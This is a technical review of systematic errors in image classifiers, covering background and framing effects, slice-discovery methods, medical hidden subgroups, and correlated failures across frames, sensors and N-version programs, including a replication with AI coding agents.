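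A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. It scored 82.3% when the backgrounds were swapped for others from the same group and 76.3% when they were swapped for random ones, so mismatched backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 6 points. This gap was 6 to 14 points for the five ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine groups. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps.

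The study by Xiao and colleagues is better known for finding that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's group instead of the object's. Like the error rate on ImageNet-A, this figure depends on a search, because an object counts if just one of many backgrounds misleads the network. Few backgrounds misled the network for many objects. The most effective insect background made a network label up to 52% of the objects from other groups "insect", but most insect backgrounds had this effect much less often.

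Xiao and colleagues also looked for photographs that a network got wrong even though it recognised the same object on a random background, and found few. Far more often, in about 35% of the photographs, the network was right on the original and wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must cause some of these failures, but on ImageNet the background evidently prevents more errors than it causes. A network that relies on the background will lose this help when an object appears in an unusual place, such as a deer in a car park.

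Developers can reduce a classifier's dependence on backgrounds by training it on pictures with random backgrounds. This raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original pictures.

Bersch, Tran and Roig found in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) that newer networks also depend on the background. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software to fill the holes, and pasted in other objects that were closely, loosely or not at all related to the originals. They measured how closely two labels were related by comparing the labels' last-layer weights in ten trained classifiers and averaging the results. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest, and it trended downward with distance for all 35 networks, including CLIP.

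The background alone carries information about the object. When objects were removed from images, six representative networks still gave the missing object's label to 13.3% of the empty scenes on average, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

An engineer could specify in advance a slice of images showing objects in unrelated surroundings, but would have to define "unrelated" carefully. When Bersch and colleagues measured relatedness by word meanings instead of classifier weights, accuracy no longer followed the same curve. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related. A person's sense of which objects belong in a scene may therefore predict a network's errors poorly.

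Bersch and colleagues also compared one vision transformer's final labels with the evidence in each patch of the picture. In some misclassified pictures, many patches still supported the correct label. Giving these patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but they measured this gain on the same pictures they had used to develop the method.

### Finding the object and changing the framing

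If a classifier's answer depends more on the surroundings than on the object, cutting the surroundings away should help. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that objects in ImageNet-A usually fill less of the picture than objects in ImageNet and have more cluttered or unusual backgrounds (some stingrays, for example, lie on the shore). In a sample of 100 photographs, they mapped the areas that contributed most to a network's answer. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, these areas did not overlap with the object.

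They then used an object detector to propose boxes that might contain an object. EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, labelled the contents of the 20 most promising boxes, and the most confident label became the answer. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, and from 44.70% to 53.95% for a version of the classifier also trained on perturbed pictures. Smaller networks often gained more. ResNeXt-101 rose from 7.43% to 22.31% with pictures of the same size. However, Li and colleagues had retrained it as part of the detector, so better localisation may not explain the whole gain.

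Even the best of these systems mislabelled 46% of ImageNet-A. When Li and colleagues cropped the photographs to the object by hand, classifiers still did much worse than people. Background clutter therefore explains some of the errors. Many of the others must come from how the object itself appears, including its pose, its lighting and which parts are hidden.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, asked how many errors the best possible framing would remove. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and cut out nine regions at each, giving 324 versions. They counted the network as correct if it labelled at least one version correctly. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.75% to 96.78% and AlexNet's from 56.16% to 90.03%. The highest score, with a more generous set of accepted labels, was 98.91%. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.21% to 66.68%.

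These scores are upper limits, because someone has to know the right answer to pick the right version. Luck also matters, because 324 independent random guesses would include the right answer about 28% of the time with 1,000 labels and about 80% of the time with the 200 labels of ImageNet-A. The rise to 66.68% therefore does not prove that ResNet-50 could recognise most of these objects if they were framed well. The contribution of luck is hard to determine, however, because the model's answers to different versions of one photograph are not independent guesses. The ImageNet result is more convincing, since 96.78% is far above 28%.

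A simpler test by Taesiri and colleagues avoids the problem of repeated attempts. They enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only its centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Part of this gain comes from selection, because the photographs were chosen from those ResNet-50 had misclassified. But retraining ResNet-50 from scratch, which also changes its answers, brought accuracy to only 2.17%. Framing therefore contributes to at least a noticeable minority of these errors.

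In the same test, regions at the centre of the image gave higher success rates than regions elsewhere, by up to 25 points on ImageNet-A and up to 23 on ObjectNet, compared with 1 to 5 points on the other collections. Networks could therefore improve on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by handling small, central objects better, without getting better at recognising unusual poses.

Zooming raised the accuracy of all the networks trained on ImageNet but not that of CLIP, which seems to need some of the surroundings. Taesiri and colleagues also collected photographs that CLIP misclassified in all 324 versions. Other classifiers that work at the same resolution, including large ones, labelled fewer than 19% of these photographs correctly.

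### Whether imperceptible features cause natural errors

Researchers use "non-robust" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it describes patterns too faint for people to notice, like those in experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. In the broad sense, it describes any cue that stops predicting the label when conditions change, such as snow in photographs of shovels. The claim that non-robust features cause errors on natural photographs can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

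The background experiments support the claim only in the broad sense, since people can see backgrounds. The cue-conflict pictures also involve visible patterns. Smoothing is harder to interpret because it removes both faint detail and visible texture, and the loss of either could explain ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. Enlarging a photograph likewise changes both the faint patterns and the framing.

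Adversarial training tests the narrow claim more directly. It reduces reliance on faint patterns, so if such patterns cause most natural errors, it should correct many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 1.68% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 2.17% for the ordinary one. The difference is only 37 photographs out of 7,500 and could partly reflect chance in training, but adversarial training clearly brought no improvement.

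Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, so the network might avoid the errors that faint patterns cause but make new ones because it is a worse classifier overall. This could hide a small contribution from faint patterns to the errors on ImageNet-A, but hardly a dominant one, because the ordinary network has almost no correct answers there to lose. If faint patterns caused half of the ordinary network's errors, and the adversarially trained network recognised only one in five of those photographs, the adversarially trained network would score about 10%, far more than its actual 1.68%.

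The reply is stronger for ordinary photographs. In the *Natural Jammers* comparison, the adversarially trained network avoided 18% of the ordinary ImageNet errors. That figure may overstate the role of faint patterns, because retraining with another seed would also have corrected some of those errors. But it could also understate that role, if the adversarially trained network failed on some of the other photographs only because it was less accurate.

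EfficientNet-B7 scored 44.70% on ImageNet-A when trained with AdvProp, which adds perturbed pictures to the normal ones, and 38.09% without it. This seems to favour the narrow claim, since it shows that learning from perturbations can go together with fewer natural errors. But other ways of varying the training pictures also help. Hendrycks and colleagues raised ResNet-50's score to 4.4% by covering random parts of the pictures and to 6.6% by blending pairs of them. AdvProp may therefore help because it varies the pictures, whatever it does to the network's reliance on faint patterns.

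The benefit of adversarial training also depends on how the photographs in use differ from those in training. The adversarially trained medical networks of Mouton and colleagues did better on most collections of noisy and blurred images, and noise and blur directly alter faint patterns. A stingray on the shore is a different problem because the misleading cue, the background, is clearly visible. Xiao and colleagues found that training against small perturbations did not reduce networks' dependence on backgrounds.

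Adversarial training could even increase a classifier's reliance on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a simple linear model with core features, which belong to the object, and spurious ones. Suppose, for example, that two measurements, the shape of the animal and the greenness of the background, are both +1 in typical photographs of cows. One classifier uses only shape and another averages the two measurements, so both give a typical cow a score of 1. An attacker may change the measurements by a total of 0.5, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lowers the first classifier's score to 0.5 but the second's only to about 0.65, because the attacker has to divide the change between two measurements.

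Adversarial training therefore favours the second classifier. On a beach, where greenness is −1, the first classifier still gives the cow a score of 1, while the second gives it 0. Whether training favours the second classifier depends on how the attack is limited. If the attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.5, both scores fall to 0.5 and the background gives no advantage. For limits of this kind, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones. They also showed that spurious cues can make a network harder to attack as long as the same cues hold in the test data. A developer who measured only resistance to perturbations would then record an improvement, even if the network had become worse at recognising a cow on a beach.

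## Searches for groups of images on which one classifier fails

Experiments on texture or background test cues that a researcher already suspects. The developer of a particular classifier usually doesn't know which cues to suspect, and test images rarely have labels for every property that might matter. People then have to find the groups of images with many errors, either by studying the errors or by using software that searches for such groups.

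### Hidden subgroups in medical images

A medical label such as "hip fracture" covers injuries that look quite different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that detects hip fractures in X-rays. A radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance. The classifier detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them among the 81 cervical ones. Its miss rate was 8.9% for cervical fractures and about 0.9% for all others.

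In that study, the radiologist knew in advance which kinds of fracture to label. For a chest X-ray classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a radiologist instead found the weak group by looking through the errors. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared cases with and without drains using the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

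This weakness was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87 because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated. The classifier was therefore least reliable for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

A specialist needs time to look through errors and may overlook a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used software to group the X-rays by the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer. Drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax images in a group with few errors, but in 17% of those in a group with many errors, so the grouping nearly reproduced the known pattern of more errors on images without drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the known subgroups. Metal hardware, for example, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

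### The steps of slice discovery

Slice discovery is the automatic search for describable groups of images on which a classifier often fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known method, which starts by passing every image through an encoder such as CLIP. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and a phrase gets an embedding close to those of the images it describes.

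Domino then sorts the images into groups. Each group has a centre and a spread among the embeddings, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of labels from the classifier. The software adjusts all of these until the groups fit the data as well as possible. It calculates how well an image fits a group as follows:

fit = (size of the group) × (closeness to its centre) × (share of the image's true label in the group)^γ × (share of its predicted label in the group)^γ

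The number γ sets how much weight Domino gives to the classifier's errors when it groups images. If γ is 0, Domino groups images by content alone. A large γ makes it put images with the same kind of error together even when they have little else in common.

To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common label. For a group of cars photographed at night, this would remove most of what all cars share and leave something close to "night". Domino then picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. It leaves the last step, testing the description on new images, to the user.

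To measure how many weak slices Domino finds, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices in 1,235 test cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases, a subgroup was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. In others, the label was correlated with something irrelevant, as when most pictures of birds also show sky. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the planted slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

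When the label was correlated with something irrelevant, sorting the images only by true label and predicted label worked better than Domino's grouping step. If a classifier has learned to associate sky with the label "bird", the images it wrongly labels "bird" will mostly show sky, so these errors are already close to the slice.

The 36% recovery rate applies to planted weaknesses, and real ones may be easier or harder to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, because a classifier may fail on slices the search misses.

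Liu and colleagues extended Domino to use the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each X-ray. They measured the share of the ten most typical images in the best discovered group that belonged to the planted slice. For the classifier trained on few side views, this share was 62% using images alone and 91% using the technical data alone. The technical data had an advantage here because they record whether an X-ray is a side view. With wrong labels in the training data, the image-only search reached 67%, the same as taking all misclassified images without grouping them.

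### Groups that fail by chance

Planted slices test whether a search finds real weaknesses, but a search can also report weaknesses that don't exist. Suppose that a classifier has an error rate of 5% on every kind of image, and that software divides the test images into 1,000 groups of 20. Each group contains one error on average. The probability of exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(20, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(20 − k)

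where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 20. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the expected number of groups:

| Errors among 20 images | Error rate in the group | Expected number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 358 |
| 1 | 5% | 377 |
| 2 | 10% | 189 |
| 3 | 15% | 60 |
| 4 | 20% | 13 |
| 5 or more | 25% or more | 3 |

About 16 groups will have an error rate of at least 20%, four times the true rate. Someone who tested only one of these groups would calculate a 1.6% probability of at least this many errors by chance, and would probably call the result significant. Someone who looks at the group's 20 images may also find something that most of them share, which makes the group look like a systematic failure.

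Testing the classifier on new images reveals the mistake. If testers collect 100 new images for each of the 16 groups, the classifier will get about 5 wrong in each set, give or take 2. In a real slice with an error rate of 20%, it would get about 20 wrong. The original images can't be used for this check because the search selected the groups for their errors on those images.

Testers without new images can require stronger evidence from the old ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, usually 5%, by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, a group of 20 images must then contain at least 7 errors. But a real slice with an error rate of 20% would reach 7 errors only about 9% of the time, so testers who use the correction would miss most such slices.

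Domino is more prone to false alarms than this example suggests, because it uses the classifier's errors to form the groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) therefore used different images to find the groups and to test them. They found 15 groups among 22,263 chest X-rays with a simplified version of Domino, then measured how accurately a classifier detected enlarged hearts in another 22,281. After a Bonferroni correction, its accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from that on the remaining images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% in these groups, compared with 80% to 94% in groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex or other illnesses.

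Chance doesn't explain these differences, but the frequency of the disease explains part of them. The classifier detected 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other images. The share of images showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the groups. Even if the classifier performed at these rates in every group, its accuracy would be about 90% in the group with the lowest share and about 65% in the group with the highest. Bissoto and colleagues therefore also compared the detection rates, which differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups.

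In the group with 61% accuracy, the classifier labelled almost every image "enlarged", whether or not the heart was enlarged. The software had used the classifier's answers to form the groups, so it had mostly put images with positive answers in this one. A hospital could send such images to a specialist, but Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded property of the patients or images that explained the errors. A more informative group contained many men with a high body mass index, and the classifier detected only about 10% of their enlarged hearts.

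*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by the balance between coarse and fine detail. To measure how much AUC varies between groups by chance, it also formed random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of labels. The AUC varied more between the groups based on detail than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. The X-rays came from four collections, so the grouping may partly have separated hospitals or their equipment.

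### Whether people can describe the failures correctly

A classifier can perform poorly on new images from a group even when the group's description is wrong. If a developer concludes that a classifier fails in snow when the real problem is low light, collecting more pictures of snow won't help much. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people describe such groups correctly.

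Johnson and colleagues recruited 15 computer science students and used a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and, for each set, described a group on which the network seemed to do badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors. The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

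They found enough matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, but only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The matching photographs came from the same collection that the algorithms had searched, so some may have been among the 20 on which the description was based, which would make these results too favourable.

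Descriptions that fitted a set well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of sets from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the worst examples of a group. For example, all 20 misclassified photographs in a set may show trains at night, even if the network recognises most other trains at night. All three students who viewed a set gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from the algorithms.

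Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that methods such as Domino get their descriptions from a separate language model, so the descriptions may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people can name, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then choose the label from those predictions alone. To find the concepts behind the errors, CB-SLICE changes one predicted concept at a time and measures how much the label scores shift. It then groups the misclassified images by their predictions for the most influential concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most strongly determine which images belong to it.

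Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods. But it requires a classifier built in this way, and it can only describe failures using concepts the classifier has learned. It also groups only misclassified images, so it doesn't give an error rate for each group. If a group consists of 30 errors on asymmetric moles, a developer still has to count the asymmetric moles the classifier labelled correctly to work that out. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some groups reflect noise rather than a systematic failure. They rank the groups by how similar the images are and how often the wrong labels agree, which should help but doesn't replace a test on new images.

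### Searches with generated images

All these methods can find only slices that the test collection contains, and a rare combination, such as an orange minivan in a snowy forest, may not appear in it. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generated the missing images in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. Their method, PromptAttack, writes descriptions from a list of properties and passes them to Stable Diffusion, which turns text into images.

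For minivans, Metzen and colleagues varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible combinations. They generated 16 images for each of 1,230 combinations, chosen so that every set of values for any three properties appeared at least once. They then ranked these combinations by the scores that a classifier gave to the true label or to a particular wrong label.

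One combination that Metzen and colleagues found was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. They generated 1,000 such pictures, and a vision transformer labelled 300 of them "snowplow". It labelled the minivan correctly when they changed only one of the properties, so testing each property separately would have missed this failure. They suggest that snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snowy forests than minivans are, and that the view from behind doesn't show that the minivan has no plough.

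With 16 images for each of 1,230 combinations, the classifier will do badly on some by chance. But a suspicious combination is easy to retest with more generated images, and 300 errors in 1,000 pictures are far too many to be explained by chance in the search. Generated images can't establish how the classifier performs on real photographs. Metzen and colleagues found 16 real photographs that matched the description, and each classifier they tested labelled between 6 and 8 of them "snowplow". This supports the finding, but the error rates on generated and real images differ. ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures but on 6 of the 16 real ones.

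The image generator can also make mistakes. If it produces a pickup truck when prompted for a minivan, a classifier that answers "pickup" is right, but PromptAttack counts this as an error. To limit the effect of a few bad images, Metzen and colleagues ranked combinations by median score. This doesn't help if most of the images for a combination are wrong. The search also can't find slices that are hard to describe in words or that the generator can't draw.

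### Expert review of the remaining errors

Wrong labels in a test collection can also mislead a search for weak slices. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked how many of a large vision transformer's apparent errors were real. They used a subset of ImageNet photographs for which experts had already listed all the acceptable labels they could find. The model scored 96.3% on these photographs, and five reviewers examined its 676 apparent errors one by one.

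In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the classifier was right, the correct answer was unclear or the original label was faulty. The paper's title refers to a photograph of unbaked bagels, labelled "dough", that the classifier called "bagel". In another case, the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and concluded that a yellow car was a taxi, as the classifier had answered.

That left 378 errors and an accuracy of 97.9%. The reviewers rated 40.7% of these errors, or about 154, as major, meaning that a person who understood the labels would find them obviously wrong. So the classifier made a major error on roughly one photograph in 120. The reviewers also sorted the errors by type:

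| Type of error | Share of the 378 errors |
|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar kinds, such as two dog breeds | 64.0% |
| Object not on the list but similar to one that is, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a screen but no computer | 13.8% |
| Untypical example of the correct label | 7.9% |

A second leading classifier of the time had similar proportions, with 35.7% of its errors rated major and 12.9% attributed to spurious correlation. The reviewers looked only at apparent errors, so they would have missed photographs with a wrong label that the classifier repeated. Those answers count as correct, so the true accuracy could be lower than 97.9%. Even so, the review shows that when slice discovery is used on an accurate classifier, nearly half of the errors it has to group may not be real errors.

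### The share of errors that is systematic

None of these studies measures what share of a classifier's errors is systematic. Domino's 36% is a share of planted slices, and the 51% that Johnson and colleagues found is a share of descriptions. The review by Vasudevan and colleagues comes closest because it covers every apparent error of one classifier, but the reviewers judged each photograph after seeing the wrong answer. They did not check, for example, whether the classifier usually labels desks without a computer "desktop computer". The 13.8% is not an upper limit on the systematic share either, because confusing two dog breeds is also systematic if the classifier mislabels one of them much more often than it mislabels other dogs.

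Researchers measuring the share would have to define slices in advance, find the error rate of each on new images, and count the errors beyond those expected at the rate outside the slices. The hip fracture data allow a rough calculation for one slice. At the 0.9% miss rate outside the cervical group, the classifier would have missed fewer than one of the 81 cervical fractures, but it missed about 7. So roughly 6 of its 12 misses are due to its weakness on cervical fractures. Twelve misses are too few for a reliable estimate, and the calculation leaves out any other slices that might account for the remaining misses.

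## What repeated looks, redundant sensors and confidence thresholds can correct

A car photographs the same object many times, often observes it with more than one kind of sensor, and can ignore low-confidence labels. Engineers use all three to catch a classifier's errors. These checks help less when a larger share of the errors is systematic, because whatever caused the first error may also cause the next.

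### Ten frames of the same object

If a classifier misses 5% of objects in a single video frame, and its misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability that it misses an object in ten consecutive frames is 0.05^10, or about 10^−13.

Now assume that it always misses 1% of objects and misses each of the others 4.04% of the time. The miss rate in a single frame is still 5%, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. But the probability of ten misses in a row is now

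0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404^10 ≈ 0.01

This is about a hundred billion times higher than in the first case. The table shows how the gap grows with the number of frames.

| Frames | Missed in all of them, independent misses | Missed in all of them, 1% of objects always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 86 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

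In the second case, three frames correct nearly all the random misses and the other seven add almost nothing. Stricter rules for combining frames don't help. A system that reacts to a detection in any one frame also reacts to every momentary false alarm, so its designers might require a detection in at least six of ten frames. The system would then overlook about 1 object in 16,000 if misses were independent, but at least 1 in 100 if 1% of objects were always missed.

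The difference also affects which repair is worth making. Halving the random misses lowers the miss rate per frame from 5% to 3%, while halving the number of objects that the classifier always misses lowers it only to about 4.5%. A developer who measured only single frames would therefore choose the first repair, even though it leaves the ten-frame rate at 1% and the second repair halves that rate.

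A test with one picture per object can't show whether a classifier's misses are independent or whether it always misses 1% of objects and sometimes misses others. With two frames of each of 1,000 objects, testers would expect it to miss two or three objects twice in the first case and about 12 in the second.

### Frames from real videos

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how classifiers' labels change between frames that look alike. They chose one frame at random from each of several thousand videos and added up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four people compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one and discarded about 19% of the pairs, mostly because the object, the background or the blur had changed noticeably. This left 3,139 videos in two collections, typically with 20 similar frames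 each.

The researchers scored each classifier first on the chosen frames alone, then on the worst similar frame of each video, so a single wrong label counted as a failure. In one example, a detector recognised a fox in one frame and called it a sheep in a frame nearby. The accuracy of a ResNet-152 trained further on video frames fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on one collection and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the other. Training on video frames raised the ordinary accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 67.5% to 80.8% on the first collection, but its drop on the worst frame stayed at about 15 points.

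Shankar and colleagues present these drops as a weakness, which they are for a system that relies on every frame. If a system combines frames, an error that disappears in the next frame is less dangerous than one that persists. The paper's figures also show that errors in neighbouring frames are far from independent. With independent errors at a rate of 15.2% per frame, the ResNet-152 would label all 20 frames correctly in only about 4% of the videos, but it did so in 70%.

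All its errors therefore fell in the remaining 30% of the videos. If the error rate was about the same on the neighbouring frames as on the chosen ones, the network was wrong on about half the frames in those videos. It might have switched between right and wrong answers in all of them, or it might have been wrong throughout half of them and almost always right in the other half. The share of objects that it misclassified in every frame could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 15%. The accuracy on the best frame of each video would narrow this range, but the accuracy on the worst frame doesn't.

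The reviewers also kept only frames that looked alike. As a car approaches an object over several seconds, the object's size and angle in the image change, so later frames may correct errors that persist for a third of a second. Frames further from the chosen one produced different results more often. However, the car has less room to stop by the time the view has changed.

All these networks are from 2019 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. The method would work equally well on a current classifier.

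### Two channels that fail together

A second sensor with its own software forms a second channel, which might recognise an object that the first one misses. If each channel misses a share p of objects, the probability that both miss the same one is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two channels' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the channels always miss the same objects. For two equally accurate classifiers, ρ equals the error consistency κ.

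Two channels that each miss 1 object in 1,000 will both miss one in a million if the correlation ρ between their misses is 0. If ρ is 0.1, they will both miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many, because the second channel will miss about 10% of the objects the first one misses, instead of 0.1%.

Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the rate of joint misses, from one in a million to two in a million. Testers could hardly detect this. In a test with a million objects, they would expect one joint miss if the channels were independent and two with this correlation, a difference that chance easily produces. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise argue that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.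 They also consider the other arguments for independence too weak a reason to accept it without proof.

Correlated misses usually have a shared source. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components, or several copies of one, for the same reason. The cause might be fog that blinds two cameras, or a gap in the photographs used to train two networks. Copies of a classifier in a fleet of cars are an extreme case because they all have the same parameters. Mechanical systems have the same problem. Knight and Leveson, whose software experiment is described below, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

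### Why some inputs defeat several programs

Software engineers studied common-cause failures long before neural networks became widespread. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority output. Its original justification was that separately written programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, worked out when this would be true. Their model uses a function θ(x), the share of all programs that teams might write that fail on input x. Averages over the inputs count each input as often as it occurs in use. If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their programs fail on a given input x is θ(x)². Over all inputs,

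P(one program fails) = average of θ

P(two programs both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Otherwise, some inputs are harder than others, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. The ten-frame calculation and the earlier formula for κ between training runs work the same way. In the ten-frame calculation, θ is 1 for 1% of objects and 0.0404 for the rest.

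In this model, voting also does harm on inputs that most programs get wrong. A majority vote of three programs fails 2.8% of the time on an input that 10% of programs get wrong, but 64.8% of the time on one that 60% get wrong. If all of a classifier's difficult inputs are of the second kind, adding two similar classifiers and taking a vote makes the system slightly worse.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs that improve through debugging. Testing makes each program more reliable, but it may also make the programs more alike. If developers test two programs on the same inputs and correct every failure, the only faults left in either program will be ones those inputs don't reveal.

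### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that use radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

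The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of such inputs would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

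Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Because the rest of their code differed, this oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

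Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment did not follow their method. They criticised the student programmers' "casual programming process", the small number of acceptance tests and the lack of documented rules for keeping the programmers apart. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. One of them, Mark Joseph, objected to counting a failure whenever most programs were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. The voter could then at least detect the disagreement.

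Knight and Leveson answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They note that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with known failure rates, and that the critics had not tested whether failures were independent. Voting can fail when programs fail on the same input, even if different faults cause the failures. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson reply that even when the wrong outputs differ, a system that can't give an answer when it needs one has failed. Joseph's distinction still matters for a car that can slow down when its sensors disagree. But if two detectors both miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree, so the car can't detect the error by comparing them.

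Knight and Leveson concluded only that their programs' failures were not independent. Voting still helped in their experiment. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a majority of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for three would have been about 0.0001%. So redundancy cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining rate by a factor of nearly 40.

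### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write and test software on their own. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages and obtained 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the programs that passed, 27 made no errors on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

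Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although different companies' models had written them in different programming languages. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The majority vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct third.

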